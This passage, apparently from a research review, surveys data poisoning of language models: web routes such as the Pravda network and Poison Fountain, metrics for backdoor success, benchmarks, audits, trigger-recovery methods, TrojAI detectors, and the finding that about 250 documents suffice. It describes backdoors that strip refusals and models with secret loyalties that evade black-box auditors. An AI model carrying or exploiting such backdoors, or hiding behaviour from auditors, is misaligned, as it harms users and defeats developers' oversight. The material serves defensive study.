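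Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to online advertisements, which also let outsiders put material on other people's pages, but got a negative result. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. None contained a text advertisement, and almost 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a sealed frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. Readable text did appear in 5.6% of slots, but no advertiser had written it. About two-thirds of it was suggested links generated by Google, and the rest was stray code. The second factor is therefore practically zero, however many advertisements an attacker buys.

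After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Both trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
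| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| An unsafe answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same unsafe answer | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing destroys most backdoors triggered by an odd string, because it drops the string. It offers little protection against a fluent false claim, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. This is one reason slanted content deserves more concern than it gets in much of the backdoor literature.

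### Claimed real-world cases

In some of the cases where people and organisations say a language model was poisoned through the web, nobody poisoned anything. For example, *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), which Hershkovitz wrote for an Israeli security institute, lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among real-world cases. The date and targets match the work of Carlini and colleagues, who altered no data in Wikipedia or LAION.

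In other cases the manipulation was real but worked through retrieval instead of training, since most chatbots can search the web while answering. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier on Security, February 2026) describes a journalist who published a page of invented facts about reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating them less than 24 hours later. That is far too soon for a company to have crawled and filtered the page, then trained and released a new model, so live search is the obvious explanation, despite the post's title.

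The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, and investigators later counted over 3.6 million articles published in 2024. Because few people seem to read the articles, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the real audience was AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

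In March, Meduza (2025) reported a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers. Meduza's headline described the network as flooding training data, but the article quoted NewsGuard as referring to "retrieved data", meaning live search.

A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found a much smaller effect. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. All 34 answers that cited the network came from prompts about obscure claims rather than well-known falsehoods. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except propaganda. They also fault NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts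 and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The audit convincingly explains the citations, but it is weaker evidence about training. A link to a Pravda page is almost by definition a sign of search, and a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without any link. Training on Pravda might also be expected to affect answers about obscure claims, since there is little other text to outweigh it.

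There was probably little to find at that point. DFRLab counted 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a single month's crawl, but a larger share of the text on some subjects.

DFRLab looked for traces of known articles in Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, by giving it an article's first sentence and checking whether it produced the rest. The test could not show whether text from the Pravda network reaches training data, because the model's data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But the lab could not recover any text from a site run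 by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Presence in Common Crawl is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned.

DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is true of the RT article, in the sense that a model memorised a piece of propaganda. For Pravda, the evidence shows only that its text reached the archive. Developers can also remove such text before training, as TildeOpen's did by excluding the network's domains from their data. An indirect route through Wikipedia would be harder to block. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found articles there that cited Pravda sites as sources (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025).

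Some opponents of AI now openly try to spoil training data. Futurism reported in January 2026 on the launch of Poison Fountain, which aims to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting text that damages their models. Website owners who support the project forward crawlers' requests to a central service, which replies with newly generated text or code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 322 of these documents by hand and found defects, such as false statements or broken logic, in 68% of them.

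The researchers then searched Common Crawl for the output of such tools. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents, of which only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Another 495 came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The remaining 55 came from a tarpit that a blogger had built. The tools' developers ran all three sites that produced these documents. The one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked did not appear in the archive.

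Filtering would remove only some of this material. In the rebuilt pipelines, the share of Poison Fountain's text that survived ranged from 0.1% for DCLM-baseline to 50.8% for C4. Its code passed the filters for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code. The code would reach those filters only if somebody uploaded it to public repositories, where StarCoder2's training data comes from.

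Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also searched FineWeb itself and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents from two crawls in 2025. Those crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, so this result agrees well with their rebuilt pipeline, which kept 3% of archived Nepenthes pages. Poison Fountain was too new to appear in the FineWeb release they searched.

The researchers did not train a model on any of this output, so nobody has measured its effect. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does not imply that this output would have an effect, because those documents all taught the model the same pattern. Poison Fountain generates new errors for every request, and unrelated errors do not reinforce any single behaviour.

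The best evidence that planted text affects models through training comes from state media, whose producers probably weren't targeting AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages from Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the text.

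Commercial models had apparently trained on such text too. When given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state-coordinated media, they completed it correctly between 3% and almost 10% of the time. To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining an open model, Llama 2 13B, on different sets of Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did a random sample of Chinese web text.

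Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before the experiment, so a few thousand articles may have changed its answers more than they would change those of a current commercial model. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. They answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, which could have other causes. Still, this is the only case with evidence that the text was in a corpus, that commercial models memorised it, and that it changed a model's answers in a controlled experiment.

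Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on language models has so far been unintentional, and so not an attack, but they worry that governments may now pursue it deliberately. Some governments would start with an advantage in smaller languages. Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media made up 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025. In FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, which covers crawls from 2013 to 2024, state media made up 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages.

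## How a poisoning attack is measured

Researchers testing a backdoor want to know whether the model shows the target behaviour when the trigger is present and at no other time. They usually report up to three percentages, but a model with no usable backdoor can score perfectly on any one of them.

### Three success measures

Souly and colleagues reported all three for their language-switching backdoor:

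- *Attack success rate* (ASR) = triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs
- *Clean accuracy* (CA) = inputs without the trigger that produce normal behaviour ÷ all inputs without the trigger
- *Near-trigger accuracy* (NTA) = inputs with a similar but wrong trigger that produce normal behaviour ÷ all inputs with such a trigger

Four imaginary models show why a researcher needs all of them. The target behaviour is again a switch from English to German.

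| Model | ASR | CA | NTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes German whatever the input | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has poisoned it | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Switches after any unfamiliar string | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Switches only after the trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that switches to the poisoned behavior after any unfamiliar string would appear to have a flawless backdoor if the test included only triggered and ordinary prompts, even though a typing error might activate it in use.

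Clean accuracy has two meanings in the literature. Souly and colleagues count a model's behavior as normal if it stays in English, so a harmless model should score close to 100%. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead counts correct answers. Its example is a small model that answers factual questions and ignores the user's wrong suggestions, but agrees with them when the trigger is present. The model answers about 88% of untriggered questions correctly, and a well-hidden backdoor leaves that figure unchanged. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, a score of 88% would mean that the model answered about one in eight ordinary prompts in German.

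Success can also be a matter of degree. Fendley and colleagues define the attack success rate as an average over N triggered test inputs:

ASR = (1/N) Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here M(xᵢ) is the model's output, yᵢ is the reference answer, and F is a success function that the attacker chooses. F can be 0 or 1, or anything in between if the target behaviour varies by degree, as toxicity does. With a graded F, a model that is mildly rude in every answer can have the same success rate as one that is vicious in a third of them.

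Near-trigger accuracy depends heavily on which wrong triggers the researcher tries. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models at Microsoft to repeat a hostile sentence after a fixed trigger, then tested random fragments of that trigger. A single token worked about half the time in the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger with fragments. Some models relied on one particular token, while others responded to triggers with a similar meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested entirely different words, which also drew harmful answers from backdoored models.

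Loose triggers are bad for the attacker because the backdoor may go off by accident and a defender can find it without recovering the exact string. Because triggers can be loose, the backdoor in a paper that reports only the first two rates may be much cruder than the paper describes.

### Measuring gibberish

When the target behaviour is gibberish, there is no particular output to look for. Souly and colleagues therefore used *perplexity*, which measures how hard a text is to predict:

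perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Random tokens score far higher than ordinary prose.

The researchers took 300 openings of documents that the models had not trained on. Each model continued them with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the average perplexity of the two sets. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models whose training data included 250 poisoned documents.

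That margin is wide enough that the exact threshold hardly matters. But an average increase can't be converted into an attack success rate, because an average increase of 200 could mean that every continuation became much less predictable, or that a tenth of them rose by 2,000 and the rest stayed normal.

Perplexity is also unsuitable for most other target behaviours. A fluent false statement barely changes it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when the target was a fixed sentence, the trigger made the model's output more predictable, so perplexity could fall as the backdoor took effect.

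### Six metrics

An attacker cares about more than success on triggered inputs. Fendley and colleagues compiled six metrics from their review of 65 papers.

| Metric | What it measures | How researchers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Whether the target behaviour appears | Average of the success function F |
| Clean performance | Ability on ordinary inputs | Accuracy, or another score that suits the task |
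| Efficiency | Effect for a given amount of poison | Success or clean performance plotted against poison rate |
| Persistence | Whether the attack survives a change | ASR(δ(M)), where δ is, for example, further training or a defence |
| Clean label | Whether the answers in the poisoned examples look right | Share of them that a human labeller would also have given |
| Stealthiness | Whether the poisoned data or the model escapes detection | Naturalness of the text, or the score from a detector |

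The paper has seven measures by the end because it splits stealthiness into separate measures for inputs and models. Clean accuracy falls under clean performance, and for a gibberish attack the change in perplexity replaces the success function. Near-trigger accuracy is not on the list, which may help explain why so many papers leave it out.

Improving an attack on one metric can worsen it on another. Adding more poison usually raises the success rate up to a point, but it also lowers clean performance. Of the 65 papers, 35 test attacks against defences and only 15 address clean labels. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers normally treat the clean-label property as a yes-or-no trait because paying people to relabel every poisoned example is expensive.

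### One attempt or many

Chatbots and agents usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce the target behaviour on one attempt and not on the next. Researchers have to decide whether to report the share of all samples that show the target behaviour or the share of prompts that produce it at least once in k attempts.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose that every sample misbehaves independently with probability p. The chance that k samples are all harmless is (1 − p)ᵏ, so

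P(at least one in k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.08, the chance of at least one success in k = 32 attempts is 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. A success rate of 92.7% that requires only one success in 32 attempts is therefore compatible with a model that behaves normally more than nine times out of ten.

The conversion is only illustrative, because it assumes that p is the same for every prompt, and real prompts differ. If 8% of prompts always set off the behaviour and the others never do, the average rate per sample is 8%, and the share of prompts that set it off at least once in 32 attempts is also 8%. For a given average, the formula gives the highest possible share. Variation between prompts lowers it, because further attempts on a prompt that has already succeeded add nothing.

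*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports how often its models produced the attacker's command on one set of prompts without the trigger, both per sample and per prompt. After post-training, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and at least once in 32 attempts for at most 1.0% of prompts. If every attempt independently had a 0.06% chance of producing the command, the per-prompt figure would be 1.9%. The reported figure is lower, as expected, although the two maximums may come from different models.

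Which figure is more useful depends on the harm. An agent can do serious damage by running a destructive command just once, so an attacker who can try repeatedly will care about the chance of at least one success. For a chatbot that recommends one brand over another, the share of slanted answers is more useful. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) adds that an unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or if the trigger appears often. It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020.

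Unreliable backdoors may also be harder to detect. TrojAI's main test for large language models included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors separated these models perfectly from clean ones. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models that had fallen short of 95%. The results varied widely, and the worst was roughly chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models the detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. Still, a benchmark that includes only reliable backdoors may make detectors look better than they are.

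### Controls

An attack success rate of 60% is hard to interpret unless we know how often an unpoisoned model would show the target behaviour on the same inputs. The trigger might be a phrase that changes any model's answers, or the target behaviour might be common anyway. Researchers can check by giving the triggered inputs to a *clean control*, a model trained in the same way without the poisoned examples.

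Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, built this comparison into their scores. One of their attacks tries to make a model mention a particular name, such as a company's. They write f for the share of answers that contain it:

attack success = f(poisoned model, trigger) − f(clean model)

stealthiness = 1 − |f(poisoned model, no trigger) − f(clean model)|

If the name appears in 30% of the poisoned model's triggered answers, 3% of its other answers and 2% of the clean model's answers, the attack success is 28 percentage points and the stealthiness is 99%. Both formulas use the same clean-model frequency, but the trigger was an ordinary question asking for an opinion, which could change what even a clean model talks about. Separating that effect from the backdoor's requires measuring the clean model's frequency both with and without the trigger.

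Researchers also need to test the poisoned model without the trigger, ideally on otherwise identical prompts. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this by deleting the trigger from each of 100 attacked prompts. If the clean prompts came from somewhere else, a difference in the answers might be due to the prompts' topics rather than the trigger.

The same problem arises in tests of detectors. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a backdoor was active. The probes seemed to work well on the raw input, before the model had processed it, but they were only recognising the last word of the trigger. When the evaluators added that word to the clean prompts, accuracy on the raw input dropped to chance. Deeper in the network, the probes remained accurate even with this control.

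Test prompts should not appear in the training data, because a model may have memorised the poisoned examples. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They then tested the models on requests from the same source as the poison, on a separate benchmark, and on three more collections that they had not used for training or for choosing models. The backdoors generally also worked on requests from the other sources.

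Training results also vary with the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the data. Souly and colleagues trained each pretraining configuration with three seeds and plotted the mean, lowest and highest results. For one 4-billion-parameter condition in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the mean was 16.2%, but the runs ranged from 3.9% to 26.0%, so a researcher with a single run could have reported either a marginal attack or a fairly strong one. The paper's clean controls had only one run for each model size, which is easier to excuse because their rates of the target behaviour were very close to zero.

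Finally, somebody has to decide whether each output counts as a success. For some target behaviours a string match is enough, but for sentiment or harmful compliance researchers increasingly use another language model as a judge. Judges make mistakes. If a judge correctly recognises a share s of the bad outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

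where p is the true rate. A judge with f = 5% will report a 5% success rate for a model that never misbehaves. Over 32 independent attempts, that becomes 81%. Running the judge on the clean control's outputs exposes this kind of error, and a sample of human labels can show what the judge misses.

Hughes and colleagues used the same judge for triggered and untriggered outputs, which keeps the comparison fair as long as the judge's errors are similar for both. For attacks on a named person, they calculated the share of negative answers among only those that discussed the person. This excludes negativity unrelated to the person, but it could give a high rate to a model that seldom mentions its target.

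### What the benchmarks cover

PoisonBench tests poisoning during preference training. Fu and colleagues altered 3% of one preference dataset to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and 5% of another to make them less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions after a trigger. They trained 21 open models on the altered data.

The models varied widely in how often they learned to insert the names. Averaged over the four names, attack success was 82 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 but below 1 for the 9-billion-parameter Yi 1.5. Llama 2 scored 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 at 13 billion. Success also varied by target within a single model, with Llama 3 8B reaching 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. A success rate for one model and one target is therefore poor evidence about any other combination.

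PoisonBench's stealthiness score distinguishes between models much less. It was above 92% on average for every model with published results, because a model rarely mentions Starbucks when the trigger is absent, poisoned or not. The score would not change if the model had become ruder or easier to manipulate. The main experiments use one fixed trigger and one training method, DPO, although the paper includes some tests of other algorithms, other poison rates, and triggers that were absent from the poisoned data.

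BackdoorLLM (Li, Huang and co-workers, 2025) covers more kinds of attack. According to Hughes and colleagues, it tests eight attack methods on three families of models that write open-ended text, using five types of trigger and three target behaviours. They say it does not vary the poison rate or the trigger's position in the prompt. They also say it does not evaluate defences, which is hard to reconcile with its full title, *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models*. The lack of variation in poison rate matters more here, because a benchmark that uses only one rate can rank attacks at that rate but can't show which would still work for an attacker with fewer poisoned examples.

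Both benchmarks mainly measure whether an attack works. Neither establishes whether a suspicious developer would have released the resulting model.

### Would a poisoned model pass an audit?

Backdoor papers often present high clean accuracy as proof that an attack is stealthy. Hughes and colleagues tested this more broadly on about 800 backdoored models, which they made by fine-tuning six existing models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests or made it label dangerous messages as safe. Others made its tone very negative, either in general or towards one famous person. Most models had a poison rate of 10%, and every configuration had a matched clean control.

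Some of these backdoors did not work, although the abstract describes them as high-quality. The strongest backdoor for a negative tone succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

On three common tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the backdoored models scored close to their clean controls. Their scores shifted more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In an earlier post about a few hundred of the models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported shifts of about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. The full paper reports that backdoors against refusal lowered the score, while those that affected tone raised it.

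The researchers suggest that a defender could monitor TruthfulQA scores for signs of tampering. This conflicts with their threat model, in which the defender has no trusted version of the model for comparison. An auditor who sees a score of 55% cannot tell whether the unpoisoned model would have scored 48% or 60%. A developer with an earlier checkpoint can compare the two scores, but ordinary fine-tuning can also change the score.

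Greater vulnerability to *jailbreaks* is a more useful sign. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model, poisoned or not, to ignore its safety training. In one backdoored version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median random token, added to a harmful request, led the model to comply 53% of the time. One backdoored safety classifier changed its verdict from unsafe to safe for 97% of the random tokens. Some models complied with harmful requests even without an added token. The 12-billion-parameter model with the strongest backdoor against refusal complied with 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, which an auditor would have noticed by testing it on an ordinary set of such requests.

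Many of these models would therefore fail an audit, though for reasons other than the backdoor. This is reassuring about crude attacks through fine-tuning data, but it is weaker evidence about poison in pretraining. Hughes and colleagues call their own attacks naive. They argue that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on better ones too, which makes the collection a fair minimum test.

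A further experiment trained models to match the original model on inputs without the trigger, to reduce the side effects. This requires control of the training procedure. It worked for negative tone in smaller models. For refusal, the average success rate dropped from about 39% to 9%, and all the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability.

A narrow target behaviour may be harder to catch than a general collapse of safety. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to favour a particular principal, and the models evaded auditors who could only question them. The audit methods included Petri, an automated tool that runs a model through many scenarios.

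### Finding the trigger

An auditor who knows that a model behaves oddly still has to find out why. In their earlier post, Hughes and colleagues compared three ways of recovering a planted trigger. The first, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly changes the tokens at the end of a prompt to make a compliant answer more likely. The second adds a reward for suppressing the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. Both found inputs that bypassed the model's safety training, but these were generic jailbreaks, and neither method recovered a planted trigger.

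The third method recovered 42% of them. It rests on the idea that a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal, while a trigger disconnects that signal from the weights that normally produce it. If B is the strength of the signal, θ the weights and x the input, the researchers calculate

σ₁ = ‖∂²B / ∂θ∂x‖

which measures how strongly a change in the input alters B's dependence on the weights. They then divide the value with a candidate token present by the value without it. A low ratio marks a possible trigger.

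The full paper also tests a much simpler method, which adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list. This is reasonable for a one-token trigger, because a defender could try the model's entire vocabulary, but no defender could list every possible phrase. The method also worked less well on models that nearly any token could jailbreak, and in one of them the real trigger ranked 345th.

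### Whether the defender knows the attacker's aim

All of these searches need a score to maximise, so the defender has to know which behaviour to look for. In their post, Hughes and colleagues argue that defending against a good backdoor is impossible without that knowledge. Models contain many harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for it, and the defender would keep finding those instead. A good backdoor also, by definition, leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

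Bullwinkel and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. Their scanner relies on the fact that fine-tuned models tend to memorise poisoned examples. It gives the model only the formatting marker that precedes a user's message and samples continuations with 510 different settings. The model often responds by reproducing its training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and predictions. It then checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's answers in the expected way.

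The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors whose target was a fixed sentence. It is therefore too strong to call detection impossible without knowing the attacker's aim, at least for fine-tuned backdoors with a fixed output. But the last step still uses some knowledge of that aim. For fixed outputs, the scanner checks whether answers to different questions become alike, which is a fairly general test. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it runs a tool that counts such flaws, so someone must already have thought to look for them.

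Memorisation may also fail to reveal the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 unprompted outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that a model is less likely to reveal a trigger defined by meaning than one that is a fixed string.

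A defender who knows the attack's aim may still not find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows exactly what the backdoored model does and wants to find out when it does so. In toy models, they could reconstruct triggers based on meaning, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

Assuming that the attacker's aim is known is a reasonable starting point for auditing some threats and a serious limitation for others. A company worried about sabotaged code can search for it, but an auditor with no particular suspicion has to check for many possible aims, and each additional search adds another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent searches, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag about 64% of clean models.

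### False alarms and the lessons of TrojAI

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. On a public hub, where nearly every model is presumably clean, even a much lower rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If 10 of 10,000 models contain a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 9 correct alarms and 500 false ones.

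TrojAI's evaluators struggled with false alarms throughout the programme. One cause was what Reese and colleagues call *natural trojans*, shortcuts that a model learns from data nobody has tampered with. For example, a classifier trained on images of cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. A detector that examines only the finished model cannot directly distinguish natural trojans from planted ones, because the difference lies in their origin. That difference matters a great deal to someone accusing a supplier of sabotage, though it may not matter much to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

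The programme's other main lesson is that detectors can be overfitted to the test. Teams submitted their software without seeing the models on which the evaluators would run it, which is a stronger design than letting researchers test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves. Even so, many detectors were tuned to a particular round. They tolerated changes in model architecture but were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. Methods that worked for images often needed substantial revision for text.

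Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same problem when they tried two published detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own poisoned models. Both detected fewer of the models than the team expected from the detectors' original papers, and ICLScan detected none of those with a fixed-sentence backdoor unless it was given full information about the target.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains were less consistent on models held back for a final check. Reese and colleagues still consider large language models an unsolved problem. Most of the programme's work predates these models, and it did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

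## How much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack mainly by its poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues, for example, let the attacker control up to 0.1% of the pretraining data. If success depends on this share, larger models look safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply more poison to reach the same share.

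A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal after a DeepMind model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to place about 260 million tokens in the corpus.

Alternatively, success may depend on the *poison count*, the absolute number of poisoned examples. A growing corpus would then help the attacker, who would need the same number of poisoned documents but have more places to put them.

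### 250 documents at every model size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the two ideas against each other by training models from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, described it as the largest study of data poisoning up to then in its announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

The researchers chose the gibberish attack, in which each poisoned document began like an ordinary one and turned into gibberish after the trigger. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds,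 for a total of 72 models.

With 100 documents the attack failed at every size, and with 250 it succeeded at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

and its share of the largest model's training data was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The table compares this dose with what an attacker would need for a poison rate of 0.1%, assuming documents of the same length.

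| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

The attack still works in the largest model, even though the poison rate there is almost 22 times lower than in the smallest. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack was weakest in the smallest model. In Anthropic's published curves, the trigger raised that model's perplexity by about 240 at the end of training, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

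The curves also show roughly where the threshold lies. In the two largest models, the output began to degrade steeply after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so an attacker with 100 may have been just below the threshold. In the smallest model, this took about 150 to 250 documents.

Model size and corpus size grew together in this comparison, so two effects could have cancelled out. More clean text might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate these effects because they change the corpus but keep the model the same. For the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora. This suggests that dilution is weak, although the runs covered only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest model sizes.

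### Other mixtures, and fine-tuning

To test more conditions with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B from its halfway checkpoint, using the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% of the training examples. At lower rates, the model trained on far more clean text before it had seen a given number of poisoned examples, but the attack success rate at that point was about the same as at higher rates.

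The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they were packed more densely into batches. The training algorithm averages over a batch, in this case 1,024 examples, before each update to the weights. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a poisoned batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. The spacing between poisoned batches hardly mattered.

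They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. A thousand poisoned examples are spread over about ten batches if they make up 10% of each batch, but only two if they make up 50%. This should not be a problem for an attacker who writes web pages, because 250 documents scattered at random through a corpus of 260 billion tokens, or about 124,000 batches of Pythia's size, would seldom share a batch.

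A more extreme version of the experiment trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches that contained only poisoned examples. The checkpoints had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. Four poisoned batches were enough for all three to learn the backdoor well, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. But four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed was therefore roughly constant within one experimental set-up but differed between set-ups.

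Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. Raising the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples this took. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is a poison rate of 5% to 9% in the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% in the largest.

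For the GPT-3.5 results, they fitted the formula

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the poison count. Solving it for β shows that the count needed for a given success rate grows with log log n, which is extremely slow. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. The actual runs needed more than that, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the numbers. The researchers also warn that many other formulas could fit the same data. The one they fitted to the Pythia results does not contain n at all.

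The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best, and poison placed at the very end did nothing if the learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then. An outside attacker controls neither the learning rate nor the poison's timing, so a count measured in one training run may not hold for another.

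Souly and colleagues caution that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors and did not establish whether poison from pretraining survives realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that the difficulty of getting any documents into the training data already limited attackers more than the number of documents did. The low success rate estimated for planted comments supports this.

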